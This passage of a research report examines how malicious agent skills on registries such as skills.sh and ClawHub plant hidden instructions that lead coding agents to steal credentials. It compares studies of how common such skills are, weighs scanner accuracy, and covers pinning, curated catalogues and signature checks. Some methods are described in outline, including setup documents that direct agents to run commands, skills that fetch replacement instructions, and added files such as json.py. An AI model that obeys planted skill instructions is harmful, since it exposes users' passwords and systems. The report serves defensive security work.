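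Zenity found the campaign by running skills as well as reading them. Its free service, AI Total, has a live agent use each skill in a sealed environment stocked with fake passwords and files, and records what the agent does. Zenity (2026) reported dozens of malicious skills in public registries, including one that had more than 250,000 installs and went undetected for several months. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity has a product to promote, but Zenity's account of the Paperclip copies gives dates, repository names and file digests that others can check.

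Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. That stopped new installations from those sources, but it didn't affect copies already on users' machines, which users had to delete by hand, or instructions that other repositories and catalogues had copied. Revoking trust in installed copies requires a separate mechanism.

### What a digest can hold still

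Running a skill would not have exposed the Paperclip copies on 5 July either. However good the test, a verdict describes the content as it was when it was examined. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) list lasting trust after a single approval and the lack of mandatory security review by marketplaces among the structural weaknesses of skills. They argue that incremental fixes cannot remove such weaknesses.

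The usual defence against later changes is pinning, which means recording the digest of the approved content and refusing anything that does not match. How much it protects depends on where the change occurs.

Pinning works best when the publisher releases a new version. If the digest covers every file in the folder, adding a setup document changes the digest, and the installer can refuse the update. A user who pinned a Paperclip copy on 5 July would have kept the harmless files, but someone who first installed it on 12 July would have pinned the malicious ones. Pinning also delays fixes, so someone has to examine each new version before users can safely update.

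A skill's dependencies, the outside software it needs, can change while the skill's own folder stays the same. If a skill requires version 2.25 or later of a package, its digest covers that requirement but not the package that is installed, which may have been released after the audit. OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* recommends listing an exact version and digest for every dependency, including the dependencies of dependencies. The skill's digest then covers that list, which fixes the packages provided the installer enforces it.

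Pinning the folder gives no protection when a linked page changes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook that tells the agent to check a website for a new version at each run and replace the skill's instructions with any new text it finds. The first replacement would alter the local files, which a digest check could detect afterwards. If a skill reads the page afresh without saving it, as *web-design-guidelines* does, the folder never changes. A publisher could record a digest for the page too, but the skill would then stop working whenever the page changed, and the point of linking to a live page is to let it change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to put everything a skill needs in its folder and leave updates to the marketplace. An auditor could make that a condition of passing, or state that the verdict excludes linked material.

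Parts of a pinning system already exist on skills.sh. The installer records a hash of each installed folder in a lock file, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify, and the registry's API returns a hash of a skill's files if it has a stored copy. But the API's audit results include a time and no hash. A user can therefore learn that a skill has changed since installation, but cannot easily match the installed copy to the one that Gen or Snyk examined.

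### Do several outside firms make an independent audit?

Unlike ClawHub's reviewers, the firms don't run the registry or write most of the skills they judge. Publishers don't choose or hire the firms, so they can't switch to a more lenient one when they dislike a verdict. Snyk gave a medium-risk warning to *find-skills*, Vercel's own skill and one of the most popular on the registry, and published the result in its launch announcement. The registry also shows several verdicts side by side, so a user who sees a pass next to a fail has a reason to look closer, and a firm that repeatedly passes skills that its rivals fail will face pressure to explain why.

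However, Vercel selects the firms, decides how to display their results and sets the consequences of a bad result. It benefits from a large catalogue that looks safe. The firms benefit from staying on the registry, and without published terms outsiders cannot judge how much that matters. Nothing suggests that Vercel has pressed a firm to soften a verdict, but the public cannot rule it out.

Several scanners can also miss the same harmful skill. OWASP reports that in June 2026, testers at the security company Trail of Bits got deliberately harmful skills past the checks of both ClawHub and skills.sh.

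The firms' own accuracy figures are weak evidence of how much they miss. Snyk reported that its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues built the malicious set by scanning ClawHub and manually confirming the flagged skills. A malicious skill that every detector missed could not enter the set, so the detection rate was bound to look high. The false-alarm result is more informative, but a test of 100 well-known skills is of little use for estimating the false-alarm rate among a million obscure ones.

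It is therefore reasonable to call the firms independent, though the case is incomplete while the payment terms stay private. The case for calling their work auditing is weaker. Snyk has published its risk categories and Socket identifies the copy it examined, but the firms share no criteria for a "pass". Nobody accepts responsibility for the combined result either. In its terms, the registry doesn't guarantee safety and tells users to review each skill's SKILL.md and source repository before installing it on a system that matters.

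## Outside studies: why counts of harmful skills differ

University researchers and security firms have also inspected skills they didn't write and don't distribute. Their studies are the closest thing to independent inspection so far. But the teams have no mandate or agreed criteria, and nobody has to repeat a study when the catalogue changes. The share of skills they report as bad ranges from 0.16% to 80%.

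### Two studies of the same registries

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two catalogues that index skills from GitHub. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, then analysed the remaining 31,132. Their detector found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of these, which gives the often-quoted 26.1%.

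The researchers used "vulnerability" for three things that the detector could not reliably distinguish: code meant to harm users, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that might enable harm even if nobody intended it. A skill could count as vulnerable because it installed outside software without specifying an exact version. Only 5.2% of skills had a pattern they rated as high severity.

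The detector's mistakes don't explain the high figure. In a test against 200 hand-made labels, 86.7% of its flags were correct and it found 82.5% of the real vulnerabilities. If those rates held for the whole sample, the false alarms and misses would nearly cancel out, and the true share would be 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825, or about 27%.

A month later, a team with the same lead author searched the same two registries for deliberately harmful skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 98,380 skills and narrowed them down in stages.

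1. A search for known attack patterns, with a language model reading the prose, picked out 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network connections, file access and system commands. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside address.
3. Two researchers separately reviewed the logs and code of all 762. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original sample.

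One of the 157 skills was a calculator whose script gave an attacker control of the user's machine. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The first study's figure is more than 160 times the second's, even though the registries were the same and the dates were only a month apart. Most of that gap must come from what the researchers counted and how much proof they required.

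The 0.16% is a lower bound because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and missed some attacks. The researchers later examined a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that about 1.9% were attacks. If that share held for all unconfirmed candidates, the overall rate would rise to roughly 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off during the test. A dormant trigger does not prove malice, but if all of them hid attacks, the rate would be about 4%.

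### Counts by security firms

Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, in early February. It found a security issue in 1,467 (36.8%) and a critical one in 534 (13.4%). Critical issues were hidden instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. The 1,467 also include skills that can reach a bank account and skills that fetch web pages. Snyk acknowledges that many of the skills that fetch web pages are harmless by design.

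Snyk's staff confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand, or 1.9% of the sample. This count is also a minimum, because they did not have time to review every flagged skill, according to the firm's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026).

The headline of Snyk's announcement is misleading. It gives 1,467 as the number of malicious payloads and 36% as the share of skills with prompt injection, meaning text that manipulates the agent. In the article, 1,467 is the number of skills with any flaw, including honest mistakes, and the prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub. The headline's count of malicious payloads is about 19 times the number of confirmed cases.

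Two other firms reported larger counts. JFrog, which sells tools for managing software packages, found 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh after discarding many false positives (*2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union*, May 2026). The report's summary doesn't give the number of skills examined, so the count can't be turned into a rate. The antivirus company ESET (2026) analysed about 900,000 skills between March and May and called 25,000 (2.8%) suspicious and over 3,000 (just over 0.3%) malicious. ESET's summary doesn't define either label.

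Some studies measured something other than malice. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gathered 238,180 different skills from three registries and GitHub and compared the verdicts of existing scanners. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) counted skills whose descriptions do not match what they do.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | How the team confirmed it | Result |
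|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 from ClawHub, early 2026 | Any mismatch between description and behaviour | Automated analysis only | 80.0% |
| Snyk | 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub, February 2026 | Any security issue | Automated scan only | 36.8% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Malice, carelessness or a risky pattern | Detector tested against 200 hand-made labels | 26.1% |
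| Holzbauer and colleagues | 62,219 from skills.sh, March 2026 | A flag from at least one scanner | Existing verdicts, taken as they stood | 19.3% |
| Snyk | Same 3,984 | A critical issue | Automated scan only | 13.4% |
| Snyk | Same 3,984 | A malicious payload | Human review of some flagged skills | At least 1.9% (76) |
| ESET | About 900,000 from several sources, March to May 2026 | "Malicious" skills | Not stated | Just over 0.3% |
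| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Deliberate harm | Test runs, then two reviewers | At least 0.16% (157) |
| JFrog | Number not given; ClawHub and skills.sh | Malicious skills | Removal of many false positives | 969, no rate |

### What accounts for the spread

The counts differ mainly because the studies define "harmful" differently. Every rate in the table for outright malice is below 2%, and every rate that includes carelessness or unconfirmed warnings is above 13%.

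Counts also depend on the registry and the date. In early February, Koi classed 12% of ClawHub's skills as malicious. The share was high because one campaign had just flooded a small catalogue. A single publisher can also distort a low rate. More than half of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious came from one source, which imitated well-known brands.

The same scanner can give very different figures for the same registry within months. In March, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills for which Holzbauer and colleagues had a result. It flagged 7.75% in OpenClaw and NVIDIA's dataset from the end of May, which counts skills without a result as unflagged. Counted that way, the March figure would still be 26%. Between the two dates, the catalogue roughly quadrupled, and VirusTotal may have changed its rules.

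Results also depend on what each study counts. On skills.sh, 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill, because a repository with dozens of skills is more likely to include one that triggers a warning. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time someone reposted it under a new name, whereas Holzbauer and colleagues removed identical copies.

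The remaining difference comes from how studies check flagged skills. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and compared each skill with the GitHub project around it. A command that looks alarming when a skill is viewed alone may be ordinary in a project for managing servers. Only 15 of the cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of the flagged cases, not of all skills, although the paper's abstract can be read either way. Two reviewers also inspected 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign.

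This check costs about a cent per skill and would spare many honest publishers a warning. But a malicious skill is more likely to pass if the repository around it looks legitimate. The fake Paperclip skills, for example, sat inside a complete copy of a real, well-documented project. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a capable attacker could build such a repository. They also had to leave out ClawHub, where much of the known malware appeared, because its skills are not tied to a GitHub project.

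Some risks don't show up in any count of harmful content. The same researchers found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could register again. The skills were harmless at the time, but anyone who registered one of those names could have replaced the skills that pointed to it.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

Wu and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks check whether a skill's description covers everything the skill does, rather than asking directly whether the skill is dangerous. Their method, Behavioral Integrity Verification, uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities in seven groups, such as using the network, reading files, handling passwords and giving the agent instructions that override others.

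1. The system reads the skill's metadata and descriptions and lists the capabilities they declare. Fixed rules handle the structured fields, and a language model reads the prose and must quote the words that support each entry.
2. It then reads the code and the instructions and lists the capabilities they use. Program analysis follows data through the code, for instance from a password file to a network connection, and a language model reads SKILL.md.
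3. It compares the lists. If D is the set of declared capabilities and A the set of actual ones, A \ D contains everything the skill does without saying so, and D \ A contains everything it declares but never uses.
4. It sorts the mismatches by likely cause. Fixed rules settle about two-thirds of them, and a language model judges the rest by looking at all of a skill's mismatches together.

A weather skill that declares network access and fetches forecasts would have no mismatch. If it also read the user's password file, "reads credentials" would appear in A but not in D. One real skill presented itself as a link to a messaging service but told the agent to use it for every question and passed each conversation through a background script.

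The system found 250,706 mismatches across ClawHub, and 80.0% of skills had at least one. The 80.0% figure leaves out mismatches that fit no group and counts skills with the same name once. With those included, the share is 91.0%.

The system classified 163,754 mismatches by cause. It attributed 81.1% to oversight, such as poor documentation or permissions copied from a template and never used, and the other 18.9% to hostile intent. These are shares of mismatches, not skills, and one skill can have many mismatches.

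The skill format requires only a name and a description, so a high rate of undeclared behaviour is unsurprising, and the 80% mainly reflects how little publishers disclose. The differences between capabilities are more useful to an inspector. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* reports that the system judged 96% of undeclared attempts to manipulate the agent's instructions to be hostile, compared with 56% for passwords and 10% for file access. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with undeclared attempts to manipulate instructions.

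The system also looks for chains of actions that are harmless separately, such as reading a file, encoding it and sending it away. It found likely attack chains in 2,490 skills, 5.0% of the registry, and hostile mismatches outside such chains in another 16.8%. ClawHub itself called only 0.3% malicious. Unit 42 describes the skills it flagged as candidates for review, not confirmed attacks, because nobody ran them.

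It also says every mismatch comes with a pointer to the evidence, so a person can check it. In the paper by Wu and colleagues, however, 13.9% of capability mismatches are inferences with no specific location in the skill. An auditor would have to leave those out or find the evidence independently.

A skill can also declare all its access and still misuse it. If a mail assistant declares that it reads mail and uses the network, forwarding every message to its publisher may not add a capability to the list. Unit 42 concedes that an attacker who has studied the method could write a description to mislead the language model. Even so, the comparison gives a publisher a specific list to correct or dispute, unlike a bare risk score.

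### Testing the detectors

All these automated counts depend on the detector's accuracy, and measuring that requires skills already known to be malicious or benign. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones for this purpose in *MalSkillBench*. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from the wild, took 27 from the test files of existing scanners, and had a language model make the other 3,214 by inserting known attacks into ordinary skills.

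Each generated skill had to pass a test run. The researchers installed it for a coding agent in an isolated container, gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, and recorded every file it accessed, program it ran and network connection it made. A skill passed if the record contained a sign of the intended attack, such as a connection to a particular address, or if a second language model judged with enough confidence that the attack had occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two reviewers then examined 300 of these and agreed with every label.

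Some of the labels are less reliable than others. An attack written only in prose also counted as confirmed if the agent noticed the hidden instruction and refused it, so some confirmed attacks never worked. Reviewers read the skills found in the wild but did not run them. The benign set consists of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which Guo and colleagues presumed safe because they were popular and had passed the registry's checks.

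The benchmark still shows a serious weakness in earlier tests. Two accounts published 81% of the wild skills, and most used the same trick of requiring a fake helper program. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the wild skills but only 21.6% of the full set. Snyk's scanner caught 77.2% of the wild skills, below the 90 to 100% Snyk had reported for its critical-level detectors, and only 28.7% of the full set. Snyk's scanner also flagged 82 of the 4,000 benign skills. The full set gives rare kinds of attack as much weight as common ones, so neither detection rate alone shows how a scanner would perform on a registry.

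The choice of language model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested several scanners on the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious, along with 299 harmless ones. With a small language model, NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 20.9% of the malicious skills and 20.7% of the harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two groups. SkillSpector may do better with the model ClawHub uses. Ou and colleagues were comparing rival scanners with their own detector, which caught 73.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones.

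The best published rates come from a smaller test. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a detector that filters skills with fixed rules, asks a language model four separate questions about the rest, and sends the riskiest to a jury of three other models. On 390 human-labelled skills, it caught 52 of the 55 malicious ones (94.5%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 335 benign ones (1.5%). More than 90% of its alerts were correct.

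### Why most alerts would still be false

That success rate would not hold on a registry. In the test, 14% of the skills were malicious, but at the end of May ClawScan rated only 206 of the 67,453 skills on ClawHub, or 0.3%, as malicious. When harmful skills are this rare, even a small error rate on harmless skills produces more false alerts than correct ones.

The calculation is short. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

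1. It catches 206 × 0.95, or about 196 malicious skills.
2. There are 67,453 − 206 = 67,247 harmless skills, and it flags 67,247 × 0.02, or about 1,345 of them.
3. The share of correct alerts is 196 ÷ (196 + 1,345), or about 13%.

The other rows of the table use published rates. The last two rows come from MalSkillBench, where the full version of a scanner from the software company Sentry caught more malicious skills than any other scanner built to detect them.

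| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 95% | 2% | 196 | 1,345 | 13% |
| SkillSieve, 390 labelled skills | 94.5% | 1.5% | 195 | 1,009 | 16% |
| SKILLLITE, 157 real malicious skills | 73.7% | 4.8% | 152 | 3,228 | 4% |
| Sentry, full version | 98.4% | 23.4% | 203 | 15,753 | 1% |
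| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 44 | 67 | 40% |

VirusTotal's alerts would be the most trustworthy, but it would miss about 160 of the 206. Sentry's scanner would miss three, but the rest would be hard to find among almost 16,000 false alarms. The SkillSieve row is less certain than it looks because its false-alarm rate is based on five mistakes. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.5% to 3.5%, or roughly 330 to 2,300 false alerts.

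A second check helps because about 16% of the skills SkillSieve flags would be malicious, compared with 0.3% of the whole catalogue. Another check with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would keep about 184 malicious skills and 15 harmless ones. Two scanners that read the same text will often wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless skills, so the second check should use different evidence, such as a test run or a person's reading of the code. Liu, Chen and colleagues used both methods to narrow 4,287 candidates to 157.

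Having people review the alerts would cost more than running the detector. Hou and Yang estimate that their detector costs about $0.006 per skill, or roughly $400 for all of ClawHub in May. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,204 alerts, the work would take about 300 hours, and new or changed skills would add more.

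## Curated catalogues: NVIDIA, Chainguard and company allowlists

Most skills are harmless, so scanning a whole registry produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Curators instead list only extensions that someone has approved, which leaves out harmless skills that nobody has examined. The curator may be the publisher, a company that sells curation, the organisation whose agents will use the extensions, or the company that makes the agent.

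### How NVIDIA checks its own skills

NVIDIA publishes skills that teach agents to use its software. Several cover cuOpt, a program that solves planning problems such as routing delivery vans. In May 2026 NVIDIA described the steps a skill goes through before the company calls it "verified".

1. The product team writes the skill and keeps it in the product's own source repository.
2. The skill enters a publishing process that "can include both human review and automated policy checks". This wording doesn't promise that a person reads every skill.
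3. NVIDIA scans the skill with SkillSpector.
4. The team completes a skill card.
5. NVIDIA signs the folder, and an automated process copies it into the public catalogue, which updates daily.

SkillSpector's findings are advisory on ClawHub, but in NVIDIA's catalogue a high-severity finding can block publication, according to NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication*. However, NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* lets a team leave a high-risk finding unfixed if the team records why.

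According to NVIDIA's *Release Checklist*, the release scan skips folders with certain names, including "evals", "results" and "versions", and ignores findings in the skill card itself. The signature covers every file in the skill's folder, so NVIDIA signs some files the scan didn't examine. This matters little while NVIDIA's own staff write the skills. But if a public registry used the same process for strangers' skills, an attacker could put harmful instructions in a "versions" folder and have SKILL.md direct the agent there.

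### The skill card

NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* lists eleven sections for a skill card: description, owner, licence, use case, countries of use, requirements, risks, references, output, version and ethical considerations. The risks must be specific, so "The skill could make mistakes" is too vague, but a good entry might state that the skill sends package names to an outside vulnerability database and must not send source code. NVIDIA considers a card finished once a reviewer can learn from it, before looking at any code, what the skill is for, who is responsible for it, what it produces, what could go wrong and what evidence supports the release.

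In NVIDIA's example, a developer building a delivery-scheduling agent is considering the cuOpt routing skill. The developer wants to know who wrote it, what it can reach besides the cuOpt solver, and whether anyone has tested the solver on real routing problems. NVIDIA says the card contains all three answers, so "no manual auditing per install is required".

That claim is too strong, because the card template has no section listing the files and network addresses the skill can reach. The author would have to mention those under risks. The template does cover the skill's owner and the passwords or keys it needs, but the card is still the publisher's own account. NVIDIA's *skill-card-generator* has an agent draft the card from the skill's files, and people then review the draft. A card made this way can save a reviewer time, but someone still has to compare it with the skill.

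### The evaluation that came later

When NVIDIA described the process in May, a skill could still receive its "verified" label without being tested for quality. The company called evaluation "the next layer" and planned to measure whether a skill loads at the right moment, whether the agent completes its task, and how much text the model has to process.

NVIDIA has since added an evaluation that compares an agent's scores on the same tasks with and without the skill, in an isolated environment. In August it published results for more than 300 skills covering over 30 products. Average scores rose from 46 to 87 out of 100 for correctness and from 39 to 78 for reaching the user's goal. Security scores barely changed, from 97 to 98. The gains are large, but 85% of the skills had only one attempt per task, and the team that writes a skill also supplies its tasks.

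The cuOpt routing skill shows why the evaluation was needed. skills.sh already listed the skill when NVIDIA tested it on 29 May. The test had one task, with two attempts, which was to list the commands needed to plan routes with delivery time windows. Claude Code scored 100% for correctness both with and without the skill. Codex scored 95% with it, three points higher than without it. The overall verdict was "FAIL", and the report included instructions for the skill's owners to address its findings, which included duplicated passages, and run the test again.

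A skill can pass without improving the agent's performance. To pass, it must meet the required standard on every measure with at least one agent, but the result stands even if that agent scores just as well without the skill. NVIDIA tells reviewers that such a skill isn't ready, so they have to stop it themselves.

### Chainguard rewrites other people's skills

Chainguard sells "hardened" versions of open-source software, which are changed to make them harder to attack and kept up to date. It launched a catalogue of hardened skills in the first half of 2026, starting with popular ones from skills.sh.

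An automated system checks each skill against Chainguard's security and quality rules, which cover unrestricted use of the command line, overly broad permissions, and descriptions so vague that an agent might load the skill at the wrong time. An AI agent then fixes the problems one at a time and records each change separately. Every published skill links to a page that shows what changed and why. If the original author releases a new version, or Chainguard adds a rule, the system checks and rewrites the skill again.

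This account comes from Chainguard, and only part of it is easy to check. Customers can compare the rewritten skill with the original, which gives them more evidence than a verdict alone. But neither the documentation nor the launch post gives the size of the catalogue or a test of how many harmful skills the rules catch. Although Chainguard says in the documentation that it "reviews" the skills, neither source describes a person reading them, so by this report's definitions the process is a scan followed by automated editing.

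Rewriting a skill may also break it. A narrower description may stop an agent from loading the skill when it should, and removing a permission may disable a step that the author needed. Chainguard doesn't report testing whether skills still work after the changes.

In its launch post, Chainguard cites the campaign that spread Atomic Stealer through OpenClaw skills as a reason to buy protection. But it listed checks for outside dependencies and encoded payloads among its future plans, and its June documentation still named only the original three problems. Restricting command-line access might stop an agent from installing the malware, but it wouldn't help if a skill's instructions led the user to paste the command.

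Anyone can download from the public catalogue. Chainguard's wider service, still in beta in June, included private registries where customers could keep their own skills. The company also plans to run customers' internal skills through the same process.

### Approved lists inside a company

An organisation that uses agents can also keep its own list of approved extensions, known as an allowlist. The security company Trail of Bits recommended this in June 2026, after its testers bypassed the registries' scanners in under an hour. According to OWASP's summary of the advice, a company should run an approved internal marketplace, fix the version of each extension and control who can publish or update extensions there. OWASP also recommends hosting private copies of approved skills, requiring approval for updates and keeping a record of every installed skill.

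Trail of Bits publishes the list of plugins that its own employees use. In March, its *Curated Skills Marketplace* contained 28 plugins, 16 of which a script had converted from OpenAI's skills. A directory page, *trailofbits/skills-curated*, showed 29 in November. Employees who want something else can submit it for review, and staff read every line of its hooks and scripts. Trail of Bits doesn't make the same promise about the prose instructions, which can be just as dangerous.

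Employees can also install plugins directly from ten approved marketplaces, including three that belong to Trail of Bits and catalogues from Anthropic and OpenAI, or ask for another marketplace to be added. Approving a whole marketplace saves a lot of reading, but it also lets in whatever the owner adds later. Anthropic's *Claude Code Plugins Directory* warns that Anthropic cannot verify that the plugins will work as intended or won't change. An allowlist that includes such a marketplace therefore depends partly on checks that its owner doesn't promise to make.

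### The directories run by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI review extensions for the directories built into their products. Both publish their criteria, but the security firms on skills.sh have not published their criteria for a "pass".

Anthropic applies one policy to skills, plugins and MCP servers. An extension's description must match what it does, and a person must be able to read all its instructions. An extension may not tell Claude to fetch and follow instructions from elsewhere, which would probably exclude *web-design-guidelines* in its current form. Anthropic also refuses extensions that transfer money, unless it has given written permission.

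Anthropic's directory of connectors, which link Claude to outside services, uses two labels to show the depth of review, according to Anthropic's *Connector verification*. "Verified" means that Anthropic has reviewed the connector for quality and security, while "Community" means that it passed automated checks but had no in-depth review. The developer of a verified connector can still change its tools at any time. Anthropic says it conducts initial and ongoing reviews, but under the directory terms it has no obligation to monitor listed software. The terms also require developers to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their extensions.

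OpenAI describes its process in more detail. Publishers must first verify their identity. If their plugin connects to an MCP server, they also provide a test account, a video, five examples of requests the plugin should handle and three of requests it should not. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes automated checks followed by a review team's decision, which publishers can appeal. OpenAI scans skills automatically, and a plugin that contains only skills doesn't need the test examples.

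OpenAI has an unusually clear rule for updates. A changed skill requires a new upload, which is checked and reviewed separately. For MCP servers, which run on the publisher's computers, OpenAI scans the tools every day. If a change to a tool's description raises a warning, OpenAI holds back the change and keeps using the approved description. New tools stay unavailable until they pass. This would catch a server that suddenly advertised a tool for reading passwords. It may miss a server that changes what a tool does without changing its description, because OpenAI doesn't host the code.

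### A few hundred skills out of a million

Curated catalogues cover very little of what people publish. NVIDIA's catalogue has about 300 skills, equal to about 0.03% of the million on skills.sh, and they concern only NVIDIA's products. Trail of Bits has 29 plugins, although one plugin can contain several skills.

These shares understate how many users a curator can protect, because a curator could review the most popular skills first. *web-design-guidelines* is one of a million listings but accounts for roughly 0.3% of the nearly 280 million installations. Anyone who needs an obscure skill still has to go without it, review it themselves or install it unchecked from an open registry.

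A small catalogue also makes responsibility clearer. Each NVIDIA skill has a named product team, and NVIDIA directs fault reports to that team's repository. The team can correct the skill, whereas a security firm can only change its verdict. But NVIDIA writes the skills, makes the scanner and runs the evaluation, so its "verified" label is not independent.

Separate catalogues also repeat one another's work. After NVIDIA checks a skill, it sends copies to skills.sh, ClawHub and other marketplaces, where more scanners examine them. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *cuopt-routing-api-python* (2026) passed the routing skill on 25 May and described its network connections as limited to the user's own machine. Four days later, NVIDIA's scan warned that a sample command would open the cuOpt server to every network the machine was connected to. The second check was useful, but a company with its own allowlist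 would have to examine the skill again or decide which result to trust.

Anthropic requires developers to own or control any online service their extension connects to, with an exception for plugins that use approved connectors. Steinberger's harmless *Weather* skill relies on two public forecasting services, so it would apparently fail unless Steinberger controlled both. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* also exclude plugins that mainly provide an unofficial connection to someone else's service. These rules make impersonation harder, but they favour companies with their own online services over small authors who write useful instructions for existing ones.

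Some of the entry rules serve the curator's business as well as the user's safety. OpenAI requires plugins to do something its own products don't, and it bars them from selling subscriptions, so it may reject a plugin for reasons unrelated to risk. Anthropic charges no listing fee and says it doesn't review favoured developers faster, which removes one source of bias. But it still decides which of its competitors' extensions to list. Chainguard earns more if customers believe that public registries are dangerous.

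A company that reviews extensions for its own staff has a stronger reason to be careful, because its files and accounts are at risk. Trail of Bits can do this well because its employees inspect software for a living. Most companies that use agents have nobody with that expertise, so they would have to hire a reviewer or rely on someone else's list.

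## Signatures and provenance: what they prove about a skill

Someone who finds NVIDIA's cuOpt routing skill on skills.sh or ClawHub needs a way to tell whether it is the copy NVIDIA scanned and released. According to NVIDIA's GitHub catalogue, the company signs its skills for this purpose after scanning and reviewing them, and its publishing process drops any skill without a signature file. NVIDIA calls the signing a public experiment.

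### From a folder to a signature

The signatures follow OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in June 2025. Its designers made it for AI models, but a skill, like a model, is a folder of files that belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why signing each file separately isn't enough. Someone could combine genuine files from different versions, such as an old script with a known fault and a new SKILL.md, and every signature would still be valid.

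OMS instead signs a list of all the files (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Signing an NVIDIA skill this way takes four steps.

1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the folder.
2. It writes a list that pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. It signs the whole list with NVIDIA's private key.
4. It saves the list and the signature in a file called skill.oms.sig at the top of the folder, along with a certificate, which links the matching public key to NVIDIA. The list leaves out skill.oms.sig, because a file cannot contain its own digest.

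To check a copy, a user needs the folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's root certificate. The verification program first uses the root certificate to check the certificate in the signature file, then checks the signature on the list of digests. Finally, it computes new digests from the user's folder and compares them with the signed ones, a step described in Sigstore's *model_signing*.

Checking a skill's signature requires the right root certificate, which NVIDIA tells users to download from the same GitHub repository as the skills. An attacker who controlled that repository could replace the skill, the signature and the certificate together. The check would then pass for anyone who downloaded the replacement certificate, but fail for anyone using a genuine copy saved earlier. A company that relies on these signatures should confirm the certificate through another channel and keep its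 own copy.

Users also have to remember to verify a skill. In NVIDIA's quick-start instructions, a single command installs the skill, and verification is a separate step that requires another program.

### Three copies of one skill

Suppose the signed folder contains SKILL.md, a skill card and a script, and a user checks three copies of it.

Nobody has changed the first copy. Its three digests match the list, and the check passes.

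In another copy, someone has changed one digit of a network address in SKILL.md. Even a one-character edit changes the file's digest, so the check fails although the other two files still match. Deleting a file also makes the check fail. Red Hat signed an IBM model, removed one configuration file and got the error "Signature mismatch". The program can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so a user who corrects a spelling mistake in a signed skill will see the same failure.

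The last copy has all three original files and an extra one that NVIDIA never signed. Here the result depends on a setting.

| Change after signing | Strict check | Check that ignores unsigned files |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass |
| One character edited | Fail | Fail |
| One unsigned file added | Fail | Pass |

In its documentation, NVIDIA prefers the strict check for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow extra files. But its sample commands in the catalogue and in the blog post introducing its verified skills include the option to ignore unsigned files, and NVIDIA gives no reason in either place. IBM, which signs some of its models in the same format, tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files.

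With the lenient setting, a pass means only that NVIDIA's files are present and intact, so the folder may also contain files that NVIDIA didn't release. An extra file can do harm even if no signed file mentions it. When a Python script imports a standard module such as "json", Python normally looks in the script's own folder first, so a file called json.py added there could run in place of the real module. An agent looking through the folder for setup instructions might also open a document that someone has added. The harmful instructions in the fake Paperclip skills arrived in such a document.

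Extra files can be legitimate, such as a log or a test report created after signing. A narrower exception would cover those. IBM's command, for example, exempts only two named items, both part of the version-control program Git, and checks everything else.

The verification program can have faults too. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0 of the command-line tool could report a failed check as passed and return a success code to the program that called it. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug. A company that automates these checks should occasionally test its system with an altered folder and confirm that the system rejects it.

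### Signing without a long-lived key

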